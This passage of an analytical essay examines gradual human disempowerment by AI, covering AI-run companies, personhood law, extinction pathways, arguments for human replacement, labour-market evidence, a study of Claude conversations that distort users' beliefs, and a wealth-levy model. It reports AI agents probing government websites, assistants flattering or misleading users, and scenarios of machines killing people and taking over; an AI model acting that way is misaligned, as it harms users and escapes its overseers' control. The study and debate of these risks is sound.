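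The authors answer the objection that A-corps would speed up disempowerment by asking "Compared to what?" They expect AI to produce much of the economy's income with or without A-corps, and without them a few AI companies might receive most of it. Besides the taxes and votes mentioned earlier, they suggest keeping AI out of critical sectors and letting an A-corp grow only as it earns a record of trustworthiness. They also think taxes might discourage machines less than people, since machines may have no use for leisure.

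The comparison is fair for income, because a registered company with a known owner is easier to tax than many anonymous agents. But it does not address Kulveit and colleagues' doubt that governments will keep serving voters whose work they no longer need. Limits on A-corps would work only while people still had enough political power to enforce them.

### The law in late 2026

No major country treats AI systems in general as legal persons. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause, but the European Commission did not adopt the idea.

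Several American states have instead passed laws against AI personhood. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to AI, along with animals, objects and parts of the natural environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah barred its public bodies from recognising AI personhood in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would declare AI systems non-sentient and forbid them to own property, manage companies or marry.

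A law that only denies personhood to software leaves a large gap, because a company run by software is already a legal person. The Ohio bill's ban on AI managers addresses this gap more directly, but a company could still appoint a human manager who approved whatever the program recommended.

AI agents can already make binding deals for people and companies. Nearly every American state has adopted a uniform law under which software can form a contract without human review, and the contract binds the person or company using the software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal applied a similar principle when it ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had given wrong information about a discount. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

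Agents can also spend money. In 2025 Visa and Mastercard announced systems that let AI agents pay with a customer's card, and Google published a standard for recording what the customer had authorised. The money remains the customer's. An agent cannot simply open an American bank account in its own name, because banks have to identify the people and organisations they serve.

Cryptocurrency is different because whoever has a wallet's secret key can spend what is in it, and a program can store a key. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted on social media, although its human creator looked after the money. If a program held the only copy of a key, it could spend the money without legally owning it. The program could not sue a thief, but a court would also find it very hard to make it pay a debt.

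## Whether marginalisation would end in extinction, and how bad each outcome would be

People who own a thousandth of a very large economy can still eat well, so losing wealth and influence is not enough to make them die out. Yet according to *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, humans would be unlikely to survive for long once AI systems controlled the future and an ever-growing share of its resources. Supporting that claim requires explaining what would kill people and why nobody would pay to prevent it.

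### From displacement to an unliveable planet

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, describe a risk they call economic displacement, in which most people can no longer bid for the preservation of their own species. They say that a world where machines did most of the trading and consuming would seem bleak to many people but would not yet threaten human survival. Andrew Critch also wrote the production web story.

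For marginalisation to end in extinction, companies run by machines would have to spread from finance and manufacturing into mining, oil drilling and forestry, until they could maintain and expand an economy without people. People would then have nothing to bargain with and could not stop whatever that economy did to the planet. Finally, the economy's waste or use of resources would have to make the planet unliveable.

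Critch and Krueger support this last step with what they call the human fragility argument. People need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food and a narrow range of temperatures, whereas machines already work under the sea and on Mars. Most possible states of the Earth would kill people, so large changes that nobody controls could easily lead to one of them. Each pathway to such a state may be unlikely, but there are many. If there were twenty independent pathways, each with a 5% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one occurring would be 64%.

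But the pathways probably aren't independent, since one effective environmental regulator could block most of them. Critch and Krueger also compare AI that nobody has tried to make safe to a randomly generated planet, but a machine economy would start on a planet that already supports eight billion people, with factories that people designed. They leave open how much care would be enough. Their argument is a good reason to keep enforcing environmental limits, but it does not show that extinction is likely.

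Critch and Tsimerman (2025) tell a story in which people die this way in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*. ("Omnicide" is the killing of all or almost all humans.) Robots become common, befriend people and argue for their own rights. Some countries grant them legal personhood and let them hold office. Robots then take over most work, and people become a minority of consumers and voters. Solar panels become more profitable than crops, so farmland disappears. Pollution that is harmless to machines builds up. Robots kill people who protest violently, and most of the rest starve within a few years.

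Critch and Tsimerman present this story as a possibility to avoid, not a forecast. It depends on countries giving robots votes as well as property, which few people now propose. It also doesn't explain why no charity appears when people begin to starve, even though the robots joined the workforce promising to give their earnings to charity.

### How each route could fail

If people lost their farmland, as in Moravec's prediction and the land auction, billions could starve. Humanity would go extinct only if every community lost its land, even in places that machines had little use for.

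Pollution could reach those places too. The production web story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* ends with companies depleting or destroying farmland, drinking water and the oxygen in the air. Running out of oxygen is the least plausible of these, because burning fossil fuels at the present rate would take about 30,000 years to use it up, and the fuel would run out long before that.

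Heat is a more serious danger. People now use about 20 terawatts (trillion watts) of power, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts from the sun. If machines used a thousand times as much energy as people do now and got it from nuclear fusion, a simple calculation suggests that the waste heat alone would warm the planet by about 10°C. That much warming would harm wheat crops much more than data centres.

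People could also die because companies stop supplying what they need. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), Critch divides industry into a machine economy, which includes mining, construction and freight, and a human economy, which includes farming, health care and education. He fears that the machine economy will flourish while the human economy languishes. For example, roughly half the world's people eat food grown with synthetic nitrogen fertiliser, so they would be in great danger if its makers switched to serving machines. But the makers would have a reason to keep producing fertiliser as long as people could pay for it, and some farmers use hardly any.

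Falling births could end humanity without anyone dying early. Critch and Tsimerman leave this possibility out because killings are more abrupt and so more urgent to prevent, and they apologise in case the omission is a moral failing. If women had one child each on average, the population would halve every generation, and eight billion people would fall to one in about 33 generations, or a thousand years. But some communities would probably have more children. If 1% of people and their descendants averaged three children per woman, the world's population would fall to just under 900 million after five generations and then grow again. Humanity would therefore die out this way only if every community had too few children, perhaps because none could afford the space to raise them.

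Force could kill people who would survive the other routes. A company that wants a field may drive out the farmer, but it has no commercial reason to hunt down people living on land it doesn't want. To kill everyone, someone would have to intend it or release something that spreads by itself, such as an engineered virus.

### Critch's estimate

Critch put humanity's chance of surviving the development of AI at about 15%. He gave a 35% chance that people would lose control of one of the first artificial general intelligence systems and die out as a result, and a further 50% chance that they would gradually hand over control and die out later. These figures imply that if people survive the first danger, they have a 77% chance of dying out from the second.

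He blames the second danger partly on "successionism", the acceptance of machines as humanity's replacement. He expects 1–10% of people to tolerate an economy that no longer serves humans, and to gain power from it until they die too. AI systems could obey such people perfectly, so better alignment would not solve the problem. His evidence comes from conversations with hundreds of colleagues, which he thinks suggest that between 1% and 10% of AI developers would accept human extinction. This is not a random sample, and even an accurate figure wouldn't show that the other 90% or more would let it happen. (Critch has also founded a health-care company that he hopes will help to keep the economy serving people.)

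His dates are harder to defend than his mechanism. He expects the last people to die between 2040 and 2050, when a child born in 2030 would be between ten and twenty. Falling births could not cause extinction that fast, and resource depletion probably couldn't either. A reader commenting on *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, a version of the same post on another forum, objected that technology powerful enough to cause extinction so soon would make gradual displacement redundant, because somebody would use it to kill everyone quickly, by accident or on purpose. Displacement would then not be what killed people, though it might still explain why nobody could prevent the disaster.

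### What it would cost to keep people alive

The main argument that marginalisation would not end in extinction is that keeping people alive would cost very little. Farming, forestry and fishing produce about 4% of world output, according to the World Bank. If the economy grew a thousandfold and food cost no more to produce than it does now, that share would fall to 0.004%. An owner of 1% of the economy could then feed everyone with 0.4% of her income. A little goodwill, a very small tax or a modest amount of human property would be enough to keep people fed.

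However, food might not stay so cheap, because growing it takes a lot of land. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization puts the world's farmland, including pasture, at about 4.8 billion hectares. In a 2018 study in Science, Joseph Poore and Thomas Nemecek estimated that plant-based diets would reduce the land needed for food to about a billion hectares. Factories might one day make food from electricity with far less land.

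| How people get their food | Land per person | Share of land outside Antarctica |
|---|---|---|
| Today's farms | 5,900 m² | 37% |
| Plant-based diets | 1,200 m² | 8% |
| Food made with solar electricity | 100 m² | 0.6% |

The last row assumes that solar farms produce 10 watts per square metre and that factories turn a tenth of the electricity into edible calories. Eight billion people, each needing about 100 watts of food energy, would need 0.8 terawatts in total, or about 4% of the energy people now use. Today's food system is much less efficient. The FAO has estimated that growing, processing, transporting and cooking food takes about 30% of the world's energy.

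How much machines would give up by leaving people enough land for food depends on how far the machines have spread. If they stay on Earth, today's farms occupy more than a third of the land they might want. Machines that spread through the solar system could leave the whole Earth to people and give up only about one two-billionth of the sun's light. The danger is probably greatest when machines are strong enough to take the farmland but still have few other places to go. Efficient food production would make that period safer by reducing how much land people need.

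### Whether anyone would pay

The low cost of keeping people alive protects them only if they can pay for themselves or someone else is able and willing to pay. The UN estimates that about 670 million people went hungry in 2024, although farmers grow enough food for everyone. Humans have also let many species die out that they could have afforded to protect. A 2020 report led by the Paulson Institute, an American think tank, estimated that protecting the world's biodiversity properly would cost less than $1 trillion a year, or about 1% of world output. Actual spending was less than a fifth of that.

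These examples are stronger evidence for the pessimists' prediction of neglect than for their prediction of extinction. Hunger persists, but the human population has kept growing. People also save some species because they like them, and a single rich enthusiast can pay for a reserve. Similarly, one generous owner might be enough to feed humanity, even if all the others were indifferent.

Goodwill is a better defence against starvation than against pollution, because one generous company cannot keep the air clean while its competitors poison it. It could build sealed shelters, but it would have to protect the shelters as well as supply them. Preventing pollution requires rules that everyone has to follow.

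Competition need not eliminate everyone who spends money on people, though pessimists also argue that it would. Suppose two companies each have $100 billion, earn 10% a year and reinvest their profits. One of them spends $400 million a year on feeding people, which is 4% of its initial income. If the bill never rises, the generous company has in effect set aside $4 billion, which earns enough to pay the bill forever. It ends up about 4% smaller than its rival and stays that way.

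The result changes if the bill grows as fast as the company's income, for instance because machines bid up the rent on farmland. The generous company then grows at 9.6% a year instead of 10%, and after about 600 years it has a tenth of the two companies' combined wealth. If both companies earned 100% a year, its share would fall to a tenth in about 110 years.

Competition is most dangerous to people when the cost of supporting them rises with the economy. Even a small cost can put a competitor at a much greater disadvantage when the winner takes everything, as in a war or an auction for an essential resource. A rule that made every company pay to support people would remove the disadvantage, but only if companies could not avoid it by moving elsewhere.

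As in the land auction, people who owned enough farmland wouldn't need anyone's generosity, as long as a court or an army upheld their ownership.

### Whether losing influence is already a catastrophe

Permanent disempowerment may be an existential catastrophe even if humans survive in comfort. Sienicki and Sienicki treat it as one, in line with the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, who apply the term to any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

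This outcome doesn't require anyone to die, but calling it permanent requires proof that people could never regain their influence. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a long loss of influence isn't necessarily permanent, and a low chance of recovery is not the same as no chance. If people had no influence over their affairs for fifty years, someone who called the loss permanent would still have to explain why they could never regain it.

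Estimates that consider only sudden disasters would miss the risk that people permanently lose their influence without one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI causes a global catastrophe, and a 10% chance that such a catastrophe would lead to extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment, which gives a 1% risk. If there is also a 5% chance that people permanently lose their influence without any catastrophe, the total risk is 6%, but an estimate that counted only catastrophes would put it at 1%.

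Sienicki and Sienicki accept that calling this outcome existential is partly a moral judgement, because people disagree about which kinds of influence matter. Someone who cares only about comfort might point out that most individuals already have almost no influence over world events. But losing collective influence makes other losses more likely. If machines decide how much food people get, they could later cut even a generous ration. So even someone who places no value on power itself has a reason to object to disempowerment.

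### The moral case for human decline

Some writers think human decline could be a good thing. In 2024 posts in his forum thread *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, Matthew Barnett argues that AI differs from an asteroid because it would replace people with other beings instead of leaving nobody. He thinks those beings would probably be conscious, and he expects them to share many human moral ideas because many of them would have learned from human writing. He sees little impartial reason to value their interests less than people's, and compares giving them some control of the future to giving it to human children.

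He has also compared a gradual, peaceful loss of human power to the decline of the aristocracy. Most people don't regret that decline, because it benefited everyone else and many aristocrats continued to live well.

Barnett connects his argument to total utilitarianism, the theory that the best outcome is the one with the most wellbeing, whoever has it. If eight billion people each have 10 units of wellbeing, the total is 80 billion. A trillion machines with one unit each would total a trillion. Even if there were only a 10% chance that the machines were conscious, their expected total would be 100 billion, still more than the people's.

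However, Barnett gives extra weight to people alive now and hopes AI will extend their lives. He says he probably wouldn't accept a 40-percentage-point increase in the risk of human extinction even to cure ageing.

The philosopher Derek Shiller goes further in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He argues that people have a strong moral reason to make the future much better if they can do so with fairly little sacrifice. He concludes that if people could create artificial beings with better lives than human ones, they should arrange for humanity to die out so that those beings could use the Earth's resources.

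One objection is that machines might have no experiences. In the example above, replacing people would then eliminate 80 billion units of wellbeing and create none, and nobody would be left to correct the mistake. Barnett asks why anyone should assume that machines won't be conscious, but uncertainty about whether they will be is also a reason to wait before replacing people.

A commenter replying to Barnett argued for waiting, because a 2% better chance of a utopia matters far more than reaching one ten years sooner. If the future could last a billion years and every year counted equally, a ten-year delay would lose only a hundred-millionth of it, so the better odds would matter about two million times as much. Barnett answered that the same reasoning would have delayed the Industrial Revolution. But people could still change course after the Industrial Revolution, which they could not do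 after extinction.

Other objections come from people who reject total utilitarianism. One commenter doubted that many people hold it in its pure form. Someone may think it wrong to starve people, or to take away their control of their own lives, even if happier beings replace them. Philosophers also distinguish the harm done in the process of going extinct from the badness of being extinct. If people died out because they freely chose to have fewer children, the process might harm nobody, but someone who valued the continuation of humanity or its culture would still see a great loss.

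Keeping people alive takes few resources, which also counts against replacing them. Total wellbeing would be higher with eight billion happy people and a trillion happy machines than with the machines alone. Shiller's conclusion holds only if people use resources that would otherwise support many better lives. That may be true while machines are confined to the Earth, but people's share would hardly matter once machines could use the rest of the solar system. Critch similarly says that there is no need to sacrifice humanity to develop AI.

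Even people who want machines to inherit the future have reason to worry about which machines will. An essay in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, favours handing the future to AI systems that think carefully about ethics and act on their conclusions. But its author fears that amoral, profit-maximising systems could take control of most of the world's resources. If the competition Hendrycks describes determines which machines spread, those that gain resources fastest will spread most, whether or not they are conscious, happy or good.

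## What the evidence shows on the disputed points

Most of the disagreement is over five questions of fact, and by late 2026 researchers had some data on each. No economy exists in which machines can do all paid work, so the data can at best show the direction and speed of change.

### Whether machines replace people in general

AI systems can now finish some tasks that take a skilled person more than a working day. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model can complete half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives about three and a half minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023. For an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026, the estimate was at least 16 hours. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks,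 which are mostly in software and involve no physical work.

When a model fails half the time, someone has to notice the failures. Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. The need for checking may limit programmers too. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to a September 2026 article from MIT Sloan. Either people could not check and finish the extra code fast enough, or much of it was not worth releasing.

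Businesses are adopting AI more slowly than it is improving. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis (August 2026). In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting that AI had any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

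Managers' plans give some idea of how AI may affect junior hiring. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms, most of whom used AI at least several times a week. They asked half the managers to imagine a lasting need for help with routine tasks, and the other half to imagine the same need for tasks that required judgement. The second group was less willing to use AI instead of hiring a junior employee, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. Among firms whose revenue was neither steadily rising nor steadily falling, 67% expected AI to have no effect on their junior hiring over the next two years, 28.5% expected to hire fewer people and 4.5% expected to hire more.

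Rost and Stephany had predicted that AI would increase firms' demand for experienced staff, but on average managers expected to hire fewer of them, though the expected fall was smaller than for juniors. The survey recorded only the direction of each firm's plans, so a few firms that hired heavily could still outweigh many that cut back slightly.

### The gap in jobs for young workers

American payroll records show a growing employment shortfall among young workers in the jobs where AI is most useful. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed millions of workers up to June 2026. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI, such as customer service, was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and there was no sign of economy-wide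 job losses.

The 19% is a relative gap between two groups of occupations, not the share of exposed jobs that disappeared. Since November 2022, young people's employment had fallen by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grown by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, or 19% less than if the two groups had kept pace. About half of the gap therefore comes from growth in the less exposed occupations.

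In a summary of the paper, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers Has Widened to 19%*, the three economists give several reasons to suspect that AI contributed to the gap. Employment declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them. Young workers lost ground in jobs that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers gained in jobs that rely on practice. The gap remained when the economists excluded technology firms, and when they accounted for interest rates and remote work.

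But they also give reasons for doubt. The gap shrinks once they account for education, some of the trends began before generative AI was widely used, and the gap is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. They describe their results as patterns, not as estimates of what AI caused.

A Census Bureau working paper, *You're (not) Hired*, found something similar in government records. In the fifth of industries most exposed to AI, with each state's industries counted separately, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the ten quarters after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. But hiring dropped immediately, which counts against AI as the cause, because few employers could have reorganised their work around a chatbot within a few months.

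Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, think remote work explains much of the decline. New employees need supervision and learn from experienced colleagues, and both are harder at a distance, so a remote firm gains less from hiring them. The occupations that suit remote work are also largely the ones exposed to AI. Ranking occupations on each measure gives a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean an identical order, with software developers near the top of both rankings and electricians near the bottom.

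Lambert and Schindler used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When they considered exposure to AI and exposure to remote work separately, each predicted that by 2025 the junior share of new hires would fall about five percentage points more in occupations with fairly high exposure than in those with fairly low exposure. When they considered both together, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. The timing also supports their finding. The essay *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that the junior share was already about five points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT came out.

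These results do not flatly contradict the payroll study, which measures how many young people have jobs rather than what share of new hires are junior, and includes data from 2026. Lambert and Schindler also say their findings do not rule out strong effects of AI on the labour market.

The payroll gap was 15% in July 2025 and has widened since. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat this as evidence that AI is the cause, because interest rates had peaked long before. But a single cut in hiring takes years to have its full effect on employment in an age group. Suppose a firm hires 25 people aged 22 every year and each stays for four years, so it employs 100. If it cuts hiring to 20 a year, it will employ 95 after one year, then 90, 85 and 80, where the number settles. A one-off shift in 2022 could therefore still widen the gap in mid-2026, but it could hardly do so in 2028. If the gap is still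 growing then, a shift to remote work will be a poor explanation.

Young people who miss out on these jobs also do not seem to have become unemployed in unusual numbers. Rost and Stephany cite a 2026 study by Fairlie and Wu that found no significant relative rise in unemployment among recent American graduates.

A graduate who hoped to become a programmer but became a nurse is not working in an exposed occupation, but is not unemployed either. Unemployment figures are therefore the better guide to whether machines are replacing people in general, because losing one occupation leads to marginalisation only if people can't find other work. But unemployment figures don't capture graduates who took much worse jobs or gave up looking.

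Firms that use AI heavily may be hiring more people. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026) describes a study of more than 21,000 American firms by Ramp and Revelio Labs. At the firms that invested most in AI, entry-level employment grew by 12% in the two years after adoption. However, thriving firms tend to buy more software and hire more people anyway, and they may win customers from rivals that then have to cut staff.

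There would be more reason to doubt that human work will keep its value if experienced workers in exposed occupations also fell behind, and if people who left those occupations earned less wherever they went. Pessimists would have reason to reconsider if machines could do most office work for a decade and pay still kept up. Good pay before then is weaker evidence against pessimism, because the wage models predict that pay will rise before any collapse.

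### Whether income is moving from labour to capital

American workers received 53.0% of business output in the third quarter of 2026, the smallest share since the official series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Hourly pay still rose by 1.0% after inflation over the previous year, but more slowly than output per hour, which rose by 2.1% in businesses outside farming.

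The third-quarter record low of 53.0% for US workers' share of GDP is preliminary. The second-quarter figure was 52.9% when first published, according to Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026), so the Bureau must have revised it upwards since, or 53.0% would not be the lowest. Talking Points Memo's *U.S. Workers Are Getting Record-Low Compensation Based on Their Productivity* reported an earlier record low of 54.1%, which was also a record only because the Bureau had raised an even lower figure from January. One quarter's record therefore means little, although the decline over several decades is much larger than these revisions.

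That long decline is the main reason to doubt that AI is responsible. Daily Sabah attributes much of it to weaker unions and the movement of factory jobs abroad, and mentions AI only as a possible recent cause. These explanations are hard to separate because they work together. An employer who can credibly threaten to automate a warehouse may be able to hold down pay without buying any robots, especially if the workers have no union.

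Part of the decline in labor's share of U.S. income may not be real. A self-employed plumber earns money from his work and from his van and tools, and statisticians have to estimate how much comes from each. *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin, 2013) attributed about a third of the fall in the official figure up to that time to how statisticians treated self-employment income.

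Owners of capital also do not necessarily gain what workers lose. Suppose a firm produces 100 units of output, pays 60 in wages and spends 10 on replacing old equipment, leaving 30 for its owners. If it switches to computers that go out of date sooner, wages might fall to 55 and replacement costs rise to 15. The labour share drops by five points, but the owners still get 30. The extra 5 goes to the computer makers, who use it to pay their own workers and owners.

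The labour share has shown nothing like a collapse so far. Even if it fell by half a percentage point every year, it would still be above 20% in 65 years. Figures for individual industries would be more useful than another national figure. If the labour share fell fastest in industries that used AI heavily, including some with strong unions and little foreign competition, it would be hard to deny that machines were taking income from workers. If it fell just as fast in industries that used little AI, such as hotels and construction, the cause would probably be something else.

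### Whether people hand over their judgement

A person can hand over much of her life to a machine while keeping her job and savings. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of the four authors worked on the study as Anthropic researchers, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, so any bias could run in either direction.

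The study defines people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Its example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into putting the economy before wildlife when she otherwise would not, or write her letter to the council and misstate her position.

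Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for these harms, because a conversation rarely reveals what someone truly values. They had Claude models grade each conversation from "none" to "severe". Confirming a user's delusion about a government plot, for example, would count as severe. In a test, more than 95% of the models' grades were within one level of a human rater's.

| What the study looked for | Share of conversations |
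|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe potential to distort value judgements | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Severe potential to distort actions | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |

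Milder cases were much more common in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of these harms, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use. Some users sent partners or relatives messages Claude had written, then came back to say they regretted it.

The rates do not show how many people are affected. If severe distortion of beliefs occurred at random, more than half of users who have three conversations a day, or about 1,100 a year, would encounter it at least once in a year. But the same rate could come from a few people in crisis who have hundreds of distorting conversations each. The study examined each conversation separately, so it cannot distinguish between these possibilities. It may also miss harms that users never mention to Claude.

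Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with at least moderate potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025, although this might be because different people were leaving ratings or because users had become more willing to confide in Claude. Users also rated these conversations more favourably than average, which fits the concern that developers who select for approval also select for flattery. But when the researchers used one of Anthropic's scoring models to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the share of disempowering answers did not change much.

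The study provides little evidence about institutions, which are the main concern of Kulveit and colleagues. Under its definitions, help with a technical task is harmless, and losing a skill is disempowering only if people needed that skill to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their own values. A ministry could lose the ability to overrule its software through thousands of technical decisions that each count as harmless under those definitions.

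There is less evidence on delegation inside organisations. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. But Anthropic used its own models to produce these ratings, and an AI developer is not a typical employer. In Rost and Stephany's survey, German managers considered human oversight very important even for routine tasks, and slightly more so for complex ones. Their views might change if the software made no mistakes for a year.

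An experiment could test this by planting errors in an AI system's recommendations and counting how many the staff catch. If staff at organisations that had used AI for five years still caught as many as at the start, Sahoo's assumption that human capacity only decays would look wrong. If they caught fewer each year despite regular training, it would be hard to keep treating human supervision as a safeguard.

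### Whether people keep ownership and political leverage

Most people currently own too little to live on the income from their wealth. The World Inequality Lab estimates that the richest tenth of adults hold about three-quarters of the world's wealth and the poorest half about 2%. That half now receives about 8% of world income. If all income went to owners in proportion to their wealth, the world economy would have to quadruple to keep the poorer half's total income where it is.

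Ownership is broader in the United States, but most holdings are small. In the Federal Reserve's 2022 *Survey of Consumer Finances*, 58% of families owned some shares, including through funds and retirement accounts. The median holding among them was about $52,000, which would provide about $2,100 a year at a 4% return. This shareholding majority may help to protect property rights politically, but few of these families could live on their dividends.

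Wealth surveys also leave out some of what people rely on, such as state pensions. A state pension may be worth more to a retired cleaner than everything she owns, but she can't sell it and parliament can reduce it.

Official statistics do not distinguish wealth that people control from wealth that machines manage for them. Measuring the difference would require knowing how often owners reject their software's advice and whether they could still manage their wealth without it.

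Political leverage is even harder to measure. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) examined 1,779 policy questions and found that average citizens had almost no influence independent of the rich and organised interests. But *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that rich and middle-income Americans agreed on about 90% of proposals, and that when they disagreed, middle-income Americans got their way 47% of the time. If political scientists cannot agree on how much influence voters have now, they may not notice a gradual loss of it.

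Governments' dependence on people for money is easier to track. Individual income and payroll taxes provide more than four-fifths of American federal revenue, while the tax on company profits provides about a tenth. Some of the income tax falls on investments, but the state clearly still needs its workers. Research on oil states has produced mixed findings and is only a rough guide to what voters could achieve if the state stopped needing them for revenue.

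A democracy in which the labour share fell by ten points would be a useful test. If voters won taxes on capital large enough to replace the lost wages, Kulveit and colleagues would have reason to trust voting more as a protection. Davidson and other optimists would have reason to trust it less if benefits shrank while profits soared and elections made no difference.

### Whether societies can coordinate in time

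On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

The accord shows that six rivals can agree on a text, but not that they would keep to it if doing so became expensive. It also addresses a different danger from economic marginalisation, since a company could pass every audit of its safety controls while replacing all its staff and paying the profits to a handful of shareholders.

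OpenAI made some sacrifice that month when it paused training of its latest models. The Associated Press reported that the pause came after the company's agents had probed American government websites. This suggests that a leading company will accept at least a brief delay when something visibly goes wrong, but it is weak evidence that anyone would pause for a gradual change.

According to NPR, economists, technology executives and researchers signed an open letter in July 2026 warning that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did. Davidson's optimism depends on people seeing the change coming and acting on it. The letter is evidence that some people see it coming, but not that they will act.

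An agreement that disadvantaged its members for years would be much more informative. If several competing countries kept a limit on automation while an outsider profited from ignoring it, it would be hard to argue that competition defeats every agreement. It would also be hard to argue that foresight is enough if the companies dropped their auditors as soon as one of them fell behind.

Experts disagree on how this route compares with a sudden takeover. Critch considers gradual extinction more likely than sudden extinction, while Davidson worries far more about concentrated power and misaligned AI than about a gradual loss of control to aligned AI. In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) asked 75 AI safety and governance researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to say how. The options included takeover by a single superintelligent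 system and the slow decline that Christiano describes. Respondents disagreed widely, with no clear favourite. But the survey is small and old, and Christiano's scenario involves misaligned AI, which Kulveit and colleagues' thesis does not require.

A much larger survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), asked 2,778 AI researchers how likely AI is to lead to human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median estimate was 5%. The survey did not separate the two routes, so a researcher who feared a robot war and one who feared a slow loss of influence could have given the same answer.

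| Disputed point | Evidence by late 2026 | What should worry an optimist | What should reassure a pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do machines replace people in general? | Fewer young people in exposed jobs, cause disputed; no economy-wide job losses | Experienced workers fall behind and earn less elsewhere | Pay keeps up for a decade after machines can do most office work |
| Is income moving to capital? | US labour share at a record low after decades of decline | The share falls fastest where firms use AI most | It falls as fast where firms barely use AI |
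| Do people hand over judgement? | Severe cases rare per conversation; little data on institutions | Staff catch fewer planted errors each year despite training | Staff catch as many after five years |
| Do people keep ownership and leverage? | Wealth concentrated; control by machines unmeasured | Benefits shrink as profits soar, whatever voters want | Voters win taxes that replace lost wages |
| Can societies coordinate in time? | A voluntary accord and a pause after a visible incident | Companies drop safeguards when they fall behind | Rivals keep a costly limit for years |

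## Proposals to stop the advantages from compounding

A small yearly tax on machine wealth would keep people from losing nearly everything, as long as governments never stopped collecting it. Some other proposals would remove the machines' advantage before it can compound, while others would leave it in place but guarantee people a minimum.

### What a levy would do

As before, M is what machines hold, H is what people hold, and d is the machines' growth advantage, g_m − g_h. Suppose a government takes a fraction t of machine holdings each year and gives it to people, who save it.

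Machine holdings then grow at g_m − t. Human holdings grow at g_h plus the levy, which is worth t × M/H as a fraction of what people already have. The shares stop changing when both sides grow at the same rate:

g_m − t = g_h + t × M/H

Moving t to the right and g_h to the left gives

d = t × (1 + M/H)

Since 1 + M/H is total wealth divided by human wealth, it equals 1 divided by the human share. Therefore

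long-run human share = t / d

If machines' wealth grows five percentage points faster than people's, a 1% levy holds the human share at 20%, and a 2.5% levy holds it at 50%. For example, if people have 20 units of wealth growing at 3% a year and machines have 80 growing at 8%, then after a year and a 1% levy, people have 21.4 units and machines have 85.6, so people still own a fifth. If their share starts higher or lower, it moves towards 20%. A levy as large as the growth advantage would eventually return almost everything to people.

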